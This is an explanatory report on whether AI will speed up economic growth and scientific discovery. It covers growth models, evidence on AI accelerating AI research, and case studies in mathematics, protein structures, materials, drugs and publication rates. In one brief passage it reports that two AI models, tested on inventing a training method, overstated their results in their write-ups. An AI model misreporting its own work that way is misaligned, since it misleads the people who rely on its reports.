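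Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones and Tonetti, disputes whether history is a good guide to this rate. It argues that earlier machines each did one job, whereas AI systems now apply what they learn from one task to another. The blogger expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. In this view, energy and some other things would still limit growth, but human labor mostly would not. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people will keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger's forecast for robots assumes that AI will improve at physical tasks as rapidly as it has at cognitive ones. That may be true, but the reply offers little evidence for it.

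Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticizes the structure of Jones and Tonetti's model. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves everything at once, so AI research cannot advance faster than other research and speed up its own progress. Nor can anyone direct research at the tasks that limit output, although that is where the profits would be. The second omission seems more serious. A machine that could rewire buildings would become more valuable as other work got cheaper, so companies would spend more on developing one. But some tasks limit output because they are hard to automate, and decades of demand for household robots did not produce a good one.

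### The arithmetic of a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from research effort instead of output, and ask how much more of it the world would need to fit a century of progress into ten years. They use the idea production function with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. Research effort has been growing by about 4 percent a year, so technology grows by about 1.25 percent a year (0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4).

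Making technology advance ten times as fast requires about 21.5 times as much research effort (10^(1/0.75)), because at λ = 0.75 some of the extra work duplicates other work. To sustain that pace, research effort must then grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4, because the difficulty of finding further improvements also rises ten times as fast. Ten years of that growth multiplies research effort by about 29, for a total increase of roughly 620-fold (21.5 × 29). If research effort rises gradually instead of starting with an immediate jump, it has to double every year, an increase of about a thousandfold over the decade.

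Training more scientists could not come close to achieving a thousandfold increase, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could easily exceed it. In their cautious scenario, once AI research effort has caught up with human effort, it grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. By the formula, that would yield more than 300 years of progress.

The formula counts only cognitive work. The paper also allows for laboratories, equipment and physical work, but does so differently from Jones and Tonetti. It gives cognitive work a weight of 70 percent, in line with labor's share of R&D spending, and physical inputs a weight of 30 percent, then multiplies the two together in a way that implies an elasticity of substitution of 1. If physical inputs stay unchanged, the initial jump needed in cognitive work rises from 21.5-fold to about 80-fold, which is modest if AI can supply a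 ten-million-fold increase.

With the same weights but an elasticity of one half, unlimited cognitive work would raise total research effort only 3.3-fold and the pace of progress about 2.5-fold. However many AI researchers there were, achieving a century of progress in a decade would also require more physical research.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Amodei, expect intelligence to get around many physical limits through better-chosen experiments, simulations and eventually robots. Investors would also have strong reasons to pay for more laboratories. In their 2025 paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe general-purpose robots as about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person, but they expect them to become cheap. If the price of robots fell by 20 percent with every doubling of cumulative production, as the price of solar panels has, they would cost about 97.5 percent less by the time factories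 were making a billion a year.

They also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation even if medicine made none. This is reasonable for knowledge but much less so for living standards. AI produced a remarkable series of mathematical proofs in 2026, but none of them made a hospital or a building site more productive. They concede part of this point in a footnote, where they note that a sector that becomes very productive may shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did.

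### Limits on working in parallel

Even when research needs no laboratory, adding more researchers can speed it up less and less. In a report for the research group Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) challenges the assumption that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion. For example, engineers cannot double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them join the project, because they have to test each change before they know what to change next.

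Research can therefore absorb only so much effort at once. This limit depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, which includes tools for dividing work and combining the results. A simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at the same time would raise the limit, as would software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If the limit rises at least as fast as research effort, growth can explode as Davidson and colleagues describe. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to support steady growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

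Nobody has measured which of these cases applies. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start work with the same knowledge and share every result immediately. But copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

The result depends heavily on the choice of formula. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who credit Trammell for the point, try a version in which each tenfold increase in researchers adds the same fixed amount to the growth rate. The ten-million-fold increase that produced over 300 years of progress under the earlier formula now raises growth to about 20 percent a year, roughly 13 times today's rate. This calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they accept that including it makes the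 case for a century of progress in a decade no longer clear.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI companies are a natural place to look for a feedback loop, since their staff work mostly on computers and can use a better model as soon as they build it. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and organizational investment.

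The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. The two accounts can both be true. If each advance in AI is harder to find than the last, AI assistance may be keeping progress steady, much as computers may have done for science in general. But models of explosive growth require progress to accelerate, and a chief executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence of acceleration than the company's own index.

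Tests of AI on research tasks suggest why so much human involvement remains. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had knowledge of the human method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

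Both studies are small and tested models that companies have since replaced, but they fit the weak-links account well. The bottleneck is now having a good idea and judging correctly whether it worked, rather than the engineering. A laboratory that automates everything else will still be limited by how quickly someone can do these two things.

Other evidence favors the software loop. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Ho and colleagues (2025) had estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. Automated programmers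 could do little to speed up progress if it depended mainly on building ever larger data centers, so Kaplan's account removes one objection to a fast software loop.

Those gains don't establish that the loop is closed, because people directed most of the research behind them and had more computing power to experiment with each year. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. An automated researcher with a thousand ideas has to test them on the same chips that everyone else is waiting for, so access to chips is an ordinary weak link.

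### What the productivity figures show

AI has not yet changed national productivity figures much. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years. Output per hour can also overstate technological progress, because it rises even when companies just buy more equipment for each worker.

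Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centers has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the stock market boom that came with it. This effect comes from spending money on AI, and a boom in hotel building could have done the same. Furman considers the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large".

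These figures count against the idea that AI has already transformed the economy. They are much weaker evidence about the future, because earlier technologies also took a long time to affect such figures. Electricity and computers each changed the economy over about 50 years, according to Charles Jones's slides. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the US military's research agency held its 2005 race for them.

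One reason for the delay is that companies have built their procedures around people. Gwern.net's *'tech economics' directory* gives the example of robotic process automation, in which software clicks through screens designed for a human clerk. The company saves the clerk's time but keeps a process that made sense only because a clerk was doing it. Larger gains require redesigning the process, which new companies sometimes do faster than old ones. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that laws and politics can also slow adoption. The same post suggests that the most valuable results of AI research may be in health, where extra years of life would add little to GDP.

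Slow adoption could make even a huge burst of research look fairly ordinary in the statistics. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's rate of 1.25 percent a year, TFP would grow by a factor of about 3.5 in a century. If AI produced all the knowledge behind that growth in one decade and businesses took 40 years to put it to use, TFP would grow by a little over 3 percent a year, which is far above today's rate but not explosive.

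Delay also weakens the economic feedback loop, because research has to raise output before the added output can fund more research. The software loop doesn't have this delay, because an AI company can start using a better model to develop its successor the same week. If the software loop is strong, AI companies' progress should accelerate years before national productivity does.

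## In which fields has AI already sped up discovery?

AI has clearly sped up discovery in fields where a result is quick and cheap to check. A computer can verify a mathematical proof in hours or days. Solving a protein's structure by experiment takes months or years, and drug trials take years and usually fail.

Suppose that a candidate result, such as a proof or a molecule, costs g to produce and c to check, and that a fraction p of candidates pass. The average cost of a confirmed result is then

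(g + c) ÷ p

If AI makes candidates almost free, the cost of a result falls to c ÷ p. In a field where a candidate costs $90 to produce and $10 to check, results then cost a tenth as much, but if those figures are reversed, results become only 10 percent cheaper. To lower the cost further, AI has to propose candidates that pass more often or make the check itself cheaper. The formula also assumes that the check measures what people care about. A cheap check often measures something easier, so a field can accumulate results much faster than it makes discoveries.

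### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose software verifies every step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that may mean reading a few lines instead of a few hundred pages.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, provides the best measure so far of the speed-up. It ranks open math problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four, so the recent pace is about 16 times as fast.

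A ranking by mentions favors famous problems, and AI companies target famous problems, which annoys some mathematicians. Progress on the ordinary problems that fill most journals could be quite different. The list will also run out of open problems. At the recent pace that would take about a year at most, and the last ones would presumably be the hardest.

Counts like this also depend on accurate records of which problems are still open. A website that tracks the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems changed 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Such delays matter more for obscure problems than for the 100 most discussed, whose solutions rarely go unnoticed.

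djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mostly good at finding counterexamples, which are often the easiest results to check. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The largest single batch of results came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI reported complete solutions to 63 percent of the problems and special cases of another 27 percent. The release covered 90 of the 500 problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which ranks problems by having language models compare their importance in pairs. That ranking depends less on fame than djbinder's, but it relies on the models' judgments. OpenAI said almost all the results came from one AI agent working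 from one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so more than 90 percent of the attempts produced nothing worth releasing. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failures cost as much as successes, each success cost about $1,000 to $11,000 including the failed attempts, which is still less than many grant-funded projects spend on a conference. Such a high failure rate is affordable only because failed proofs cost little to produce and discard.

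Lean had fully checked 42 percent of the results. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Two of the results show how much methods of checking can differ.

The first concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip of the plane, between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis puts all of them on its center line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the strip's edge. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that none lie beyond 7/8, which by symmetry excludes an eighth of the strip on each side. The proof combines two existing methods of comparison. It apparently took far more computing than the usual three hours, since OpenAI excludes it from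 its standard procedure. Lean checked the proof, and the formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mismatch with the original problem. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. A Lean version followed, and its check took less than 48 hours, according to the news feed AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

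The second is a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. OpenAI's model addressed the same question for solutions in fractions, in a 62-page proof that avoids the step where earlier attempts stalled. But the proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by October 10. Anyone checking the proof by hand must first check those results, which belong to a different specialty.

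So far the practical effect is small. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, but the improvement is far too small to matter on real data. He also argues that new mathematical ideas eventually advance the rest of science if people, or other AI models, understand them well enough to apply them; Lean can't check whether a proof contains an idea worth applying.

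### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids from DNA is cheap, but finding the shape by experiment costs about $100,000 to $300,000, according to *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026). AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind unveiled in 2020, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. It compares related proteins from many organisms to find patterns that indicate which amino acids end up close together.

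Since 1994, a contest held every two years has scored predictions of protein structures against unpublished experimental structures. Winning scores rarely exceeded 40 out of 100 until 2016. The first AlphaFold scored almost 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 later scored nearly 90, a score the judges had long considered equal to an experimental result. By July 2022, Google DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, while experimenters had solved about 130,000 unique structures since the 1970s.

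By that count, the supply of structures grew more than a thousandfold, but the effect on later research was far smaller. To measure this effect, Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, first looked at 61,638 experimental structures deposited in a public archive between 2017 and early 2024. The number of deposits did not fall after the first predictions appeared in July 2021. Over 60 percent of the deposits late in that period used data collected after the predictions appeared, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects.

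Habit may explain some of this, since a structural biologist's skill is in solving structures. But experiments also show things that predictions miss. About 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold2 places "very confidently" are meaningfully misplaced, according to an earlier comparison that Hill and Stein cite. And AlphaFold2 usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a biologist may need the shape the protein takes when a drug is attached.

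Experimenters used AlphaFold2's predictions to work faster. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method of determining protein structures, a researcher can build a structure more easily by starting from a similar one. Before AlphaFold2, researchers used this shortcut less often for proteins with no close relative in the archive than for other proteins, by about 40 percentage points. By the end of the period, the gap was below 10 points, and over half of the starting structures that researchers reported for such proteins came from AlphaFold.

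Hill and Stein then asked whether the predictions had helped other biologists. Only 8 percent of the roughly 570,000 proteins in a curated database had an experimental structure before AlphaFold2, so the predictions added much more information about the other 92 percent. After the release, research on the unsolved proteins grew by 16 to 25 percent relative to research on the solved ones, with larger effects toward the end of 2024. This estimate assumes that research on both groups would otherwise have grown at the same percentage rate. That is plausible, but the solved proteins started with 9 to 18 times as many papers, and a small literature can easily grow faster than a large one. Papers on the unsolved proteins also became much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes the estimate more convincing.

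AlphaFold helped Andrea Pauli's laboratory study fertilization in zebrafish. The laboratory knew that a protein on the egg was essential for fertilization, but not how it recognized sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure for another protein, whose role in reproduction was unknown, led the team to propose that three sperm proteins work together, and experiments confirmed this. Without the prediction, Ryan Hill says in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight*, such a team would have had to "wait and hope" for someone else's breakthrough.

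Early drug research showed no similar increase. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to each protein and found no shift in three years toward proteins with newly predicted structures. The result is noisy, and much of drug companies' work of this kind is never published. Still, the result is consistent with a bottleneck earlier in the process, because a company has little use for a protein's shape until someone has shown that the protein matters in a disease.

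Mohnen and Gans studied much the same archive and reached a less encouraging conclusion about which proteins researchers studied. They compared 530,495 proteins by the share of each that AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. For a protein predicted with high confidence throughout, deposits of experimental structures rose by 41 percent, and follow-up deposits on proteins already in the archive rose by 64 percent, but first structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. Structures with new folds became rarer, although those are the examples that would be most needed for the next generation of prediction models.

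Mohnen and Gans's 41 percent rise is compatible with the flat total that Hill and Stein found because the two figures measure different things. Mohnen and Gans's estimate would be positive even if laboratories had only moved from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. Both studies found that experimenters used AlphaFold2 as an aid. AlphaFold2 may well have broadened the range of proteins that biologists write about while narrowing the range whose structures they solve.

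Qian's 2026 study, which Hill and Stein discuss, is harder to reconcile with this. It found that within narrow classes of protein, structural biologists moved away from the proteins whose structures were best predicted, especially when few other researchers needed the structure. The results may differ because the studies compared different proteins. Hill and Stein also discuss a 2024 study by Cavalli of laboratories that worked on structure prediction. After the first AlphaFold appeared in 2018, the laboratories run by life scientists hired more computer scientists.

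A report from Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found more encouraging results in medicine. Clinical articles were twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold2. Patents were 23 to 34 percent more likely to cite research that built on it, though the increase was about the same for other frontier methods. Laboratories that adopt new methods early may do more widely cited work anyway, so these figures are weaker causal evidence than the comparisons between proteins.

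### Biological candidates and discoveries

AI can now also propose new proteins. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had designed working binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target, for 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). Designing a binder from scratch has historically taken protein engineers months per target. Two outside companies made and tested the designs. Such tests still take weeks regardless of the software used, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. If design used to take six months and testing takes three weeks, instant design would make the whole process nearly ten times as fast. Any further speedup would have to come from faster tests or fewer rounds of testing.

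Anthropic announced a second result on September 23, which was harder to assess. The company had set up a molecular biology laboratory where Claude agents read the literature and form hypotheses for human scientists to test. A system of 950 agents searched DNA sequences for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. Anthropic said that nobody had described the pattern before, that it resembled the one behind CRISPR, and that it was the laboratory's first discovery.

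*AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that several biologists objected. Critics pointed to earlier work and accused the company of exaggerating. In a widely shared post, which the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed, one biologist wrote that finding odd genes next to repeats is often the easy part. Researchers would still have to work out what the enzyme does and then make it do something useful.

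Biologists discovered CRISPR's repeats decades before anyone used them in gene editing, which supports the critics. For medicine, a pattern of this kind is only a candidate for a discovery. But somebody had to notice the repeats first. A system that finds such patterns in a day will speed up biology if enough of them turn out to do something interesting. Only experiments can show what fraction do, and neither the number of agents nor the length of the search helps to estimate it.

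### Materials

Materials scientists can easily use a quantum-mechanical calculation to estimate whether a crystal is stable, meaning that its atoms would not release energy by rearranging into other compounds. But the calculation gives little information about how to make the crystal, and a stable crystal may have no use.

In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a neural network called GNoME to propose crystals and quantum-mechanical calculations to filter them. They reported 2.2 million new structures and listed about 381,000 of them as the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. Cheetham and Seshadri, two materials chemists, examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.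 Many were minor variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory was meant to help the production of new materials catch up with their prediction. Its robots mixed and heated powders, and its software identified the products from their X-ray patterns and chose the next recipe. Szymanski and colleagues, in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

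Leeman and colleagues disputed this in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). They concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. The software had interpreted the X-ray patterns poorly, and about two thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. Both the predictions and the software that checked the products had assumed that each element had its own positions. The robots may have worked properly, but the unreliable check made the success rate look high. The error came to light only because experienced chemists went through the data by hand.

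Automated laboratories have done better when an instrument can measure the goal directly. *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (Delgado-Licona, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that measures a flowing reaction continuously instead of waiting for each experiment to finish. It collected at least ten times as much data as earlier automated laboratories of its kind. In *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026), OpenAI described connecting a model to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six rounds, the model tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and reduced the cost by 40 percent.

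These are real gains, though the second involved a single standard test protein. Both projects improved a known process toward a known goal. Finding a better battery material is a different kind of problem, because the material has to survive thousands of charging cycles and be cheap to manufacture by the ton. A robot can run the first test in an afternoon, but later tests take months.

### Medicines

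Most drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein and change what it does. Hill and Stein divide a drug's path to approval into four stages, and AI helps more at some stages than at others.

| Stage | What researchers need to find out | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Target discovery and validation | Does this protein play a part in the disease? | Searching data and literature, but not the experiments on cells |
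| Hit identification and optimization | Which molecule binds to it, and how could it bind better? | Much of the work, by ranking and designing molecules |
| Animal and toxicity studies | How does the body handle the drug, and is it harmful? | Some, by predicting failures in advance |
| Clinical trials and review | Is it safe and effective in people? | Mainly recruitment and paperwork |

Even in the second stage, the benefit depends on the drug. *AlphaFold in drug discovery* (Henderson, 2026) explains that a predicted structure is reliable enough to guide a chemist's decision for some targets and questions but not for others.

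The whole path usually takes 10 to 15 years. Suppose it takes 12 years, five before trials and seven for trials and review, and AI halves the time before trials.

| | Today | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before trials | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| Trials and review | 7 years | 7 years |
| Total | 12 years | 9.5 years |

The path becomes 21 percent shorter. Even if the work before trials took no time, a drug would still need seven years. The HIV drug saquinavir reached patients in about six years in the 1990s, and Hill and Stein attribute that to accelerated review during the AIDS epidemic.

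A shorter path also doesn't by itself increase the number of new drugs per year. Each drug arrives two and a half years sooner, but companies get more approvals only if they start more projects or more of their drugs succeed. The trade group BIO, in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), estimated that 7.9 percent of drugs entering trials reached approval. About 52 percent passed phase I, which mainly tests safety. Only 29 percent of those passed phase II, the first real test of whether a drug works. Of the drugs that went on to phase III, which tests them in many more patients, 58 percent passed.

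*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) gives the main count for AI-designed drugs, which is still small: 21 of 24 had passed phase I and 4 of 10 had passed phase II. The phase I rate, about 88 percent, is well above the usual one. If it held up and later phases kept their usual success rates, about 13 percent of drugs entering trials would be approved, so a company would need about 8 candidates per approved drug instead of 13. Needing fewer candidates would be worth more to most companies than the two and a half years.

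Success rates in the later phases might not stay the same, however. AI may be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, in which case more drugs would pass phase I but then fail in phase II because they don't treat the disease. The phase II sample is too small to tell, since 4 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 12 to 74 percent.

Drugs from AI companies have had mixed results in trials. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is probably the best example of a drug for which AI helped both to choose the target and to design the molecule. Insilico went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months. In a trial of 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, those on the highest dose gained 98 milliliters of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 (Xu et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025). But only 18 patients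 took that dose, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Also in 2025, Recursion, another AI drug company, abandoned its drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain because longer treatment had not confirmed early signs of a benefit.

The most advanced candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that its makers found using physics-based simulation and machine learning. Takeda, which bought the drug, announced in December 2025 that it had succeeded in two phase III trials. Biologists already knew that blocking its target, a protein called TYK2, could treat psoriasis, and an earlier drug did so. Zasocitinib is therefore good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule, but it doesn't show that AI can pick the right target. Doubling the phase II success rate, which would raise approvals to about 16 percent of drugs entering trials, probably depends more on choosing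 targets than on designing molecules.

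## What has AI changed in scientists' everyday work and output?

Most scientists work on problems that an AI system can't solve outright, but many now use AI to read papers, write code, analyze data and draft manuscripts. In a survey reported in Issues in Science and Technology (2026), 58 percent of researchers worldwide said they used AI tools in 2025, up from 37 percent the year before. The effect of this use on science is harder to measure than the effect of a solved problem, because it is spread over millions of small tasks. Most studies look at scientists' time or their papers.

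### Time saved and time spent checking

Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT published the broadest study in September 2026. It drew on 15 million anonymized interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized models such as AlphaFold, and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of those surveyed used AI every day. Researchers used language models mostly for general analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialized models for predictions in their own field. On average they reported saving just under 7 hours a week and put most of that time into more research.

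The 7-hour figure is the scientists' own estimate of how long their work would have taken without AI, which is hard to judge. The journalist Peter Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that the researchers came from online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Google also sells the tool, so it has an interest in a high figure.

Among scientists who save time with AI, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. If checking takes a quarter of the 7 hours saved, a scientist with a 40-hour week can do the same work in just under 35 hours, and could produce about 15 percent more by spending the remaining time on similar work. If every researcher did so, the idea production function with λ at 1 implies that technology would grow by 2.3 percent a year instead of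 2, at least initially.

Even that is optimistic if the saved hours come from tasks that weren't holding the research back. About 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. This is what Benjamin Jones's model of research tasks predicts. A backlog can be useful, since a laboratory with more hypotheses than it can test can pick better ones. But Codreanu told Annelies Gamble, in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), that the study didn't assess the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering.

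About half of the scientists also said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, but most said it had made research agendas broader and more ambitious. Both could be true if AI shows people more possibilities but helps most with the obvious ones.

OpenAI's records show in more detail what scientists ask for. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed over 500,000 messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. When looking for a research direction, scientists often asked the AI to propose one, but they usually brought their own idea when working out a specific question. They asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of requests.

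In the same study, 98 percent of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, which is unsurprising because they had signed up for the product. In the 2025 survey, only 22 percent of US respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work, and only 27 percent worldwide felt adequately trained to use it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) suggests that scientists mostly have to devise their own checks on AI-written code. Some run the code on a small dataset where they can see at once whether the output is right.

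### How many more papers?

If scientists use AI mostly for reading and writing, they should be producing more papers. Testing this requires knowing which authors use AI, and few disclose it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 1.5 percent of medical manuscripts do. Authors have a reason not to disclose AI use, because readers rate a manuscript lower when they know that AI helped to write it. Disclosure is growing in mathematics, where the share of preprints (papers posted online before peer review) that reported substantive AI use rose from about 1 percent in March 2026 to 14 percent in August, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

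Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, inferred AI use from the text instead. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). To estimate how often human authors and GPT-3.5 use each word, they compared abstracts from before 2023 with GPT-3.5's rewrites of them. They then flagged later abstracts whose word use was more like GPT-3.5's. This method misses AI use when authors heavily edit the AI's text, and it doesn't identify which co-author used AI.

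After an author's first abstract flagged for AI use, their output rose by 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on bioRxiv and 60 percent on SSRN, relative to similar authors with no flagged abstracts. The smallest increase for any group was 23.7 percent, on arXiv, among researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. The largest was 89.3 percent, on bioRxiv, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. This pattern makes sense if AI helps mainly by making it easier to write in a second language.

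The size of these increases is doubtful, however, because the study dates adoption from a researcher's first flagged abstract. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that this method would make output appear to rise even if AI had no effect. Suppose that a researcher posts one paper a month on average and that a useless detector flags 30 percent of papers at random. The month before the first flag can't contain a flagged paper, and months without flagged papers tend to have fewer papers overall, so that month has 0.7 papers on average. Later months have the usual average of 1, so output seems to jump by 43 percent.

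Renault and colleagues then tested this on real arXiv data, and output appeared to rise in all three of their tests. They replaced the detector with random flags, then with a rule that flagged any abstract containing a common word such as "data". They also ran an AI detector on papers from before ChatGPT existed.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, that the problem is real but argue that it explains only part of the increase. Their detector flags 5 to 15 percent of papers, depending on how strict it is, and flagging papers at random at the same rate produces a smaller increase than the detector does. They also tried methods that avoid the problem. One compared how much authors flagged in 2023 produced in the first half of 2022 and in the first half of 2024. Another compared newly flagged authors with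 a group that included authors who would be flagged later.

| Method | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| Original study, by site | 36% to 60% |
| Renault and colleagues' replication on arXiv | about 43% |
| Same, flagging common words | about 45% |
| Same, flagging papers at random | about 35% |
| Same, before ChatGPT existed | about 12% |
| Reply: first half of 2024 against first half of 2022 | 17% to 25% |
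| Reply: comparison group with future adopters | about 7%, as a lower bound |

The evidence up to mid-2024 better supports a rise of 7 to 25 percent than the original figures. AI may not have caused even that increase, since early adopters may have been about to write more anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues make no causal claim in either paper.

Models have improved greatly since then, and newer data show larger increases. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025, revised October 2026) followed 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences and counted their peer-reviewed articles, which are harder to produce than preprints. Authors whose titles and abstracts began to contain more words typical of AI writing published 19 percent more than similar authors in 2023, 42 percent more in 2024 and 72 percent more in 2025. The average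 prestige of the journals they published in rose by only about 1 percent.

Journals of about the same standing accepted the extra papers, which counts against the idea that AI only helps people write poor papers. But researchers who stopped publishing after 2022 couldn't show the change in vocabulary used to identify AI users, so the AI-assisted group may contain too many people who were going to publish more anyway. Leading journals also have limited space, and if AI-assisted authors took some of it from others, their gain overstates the gain to science.

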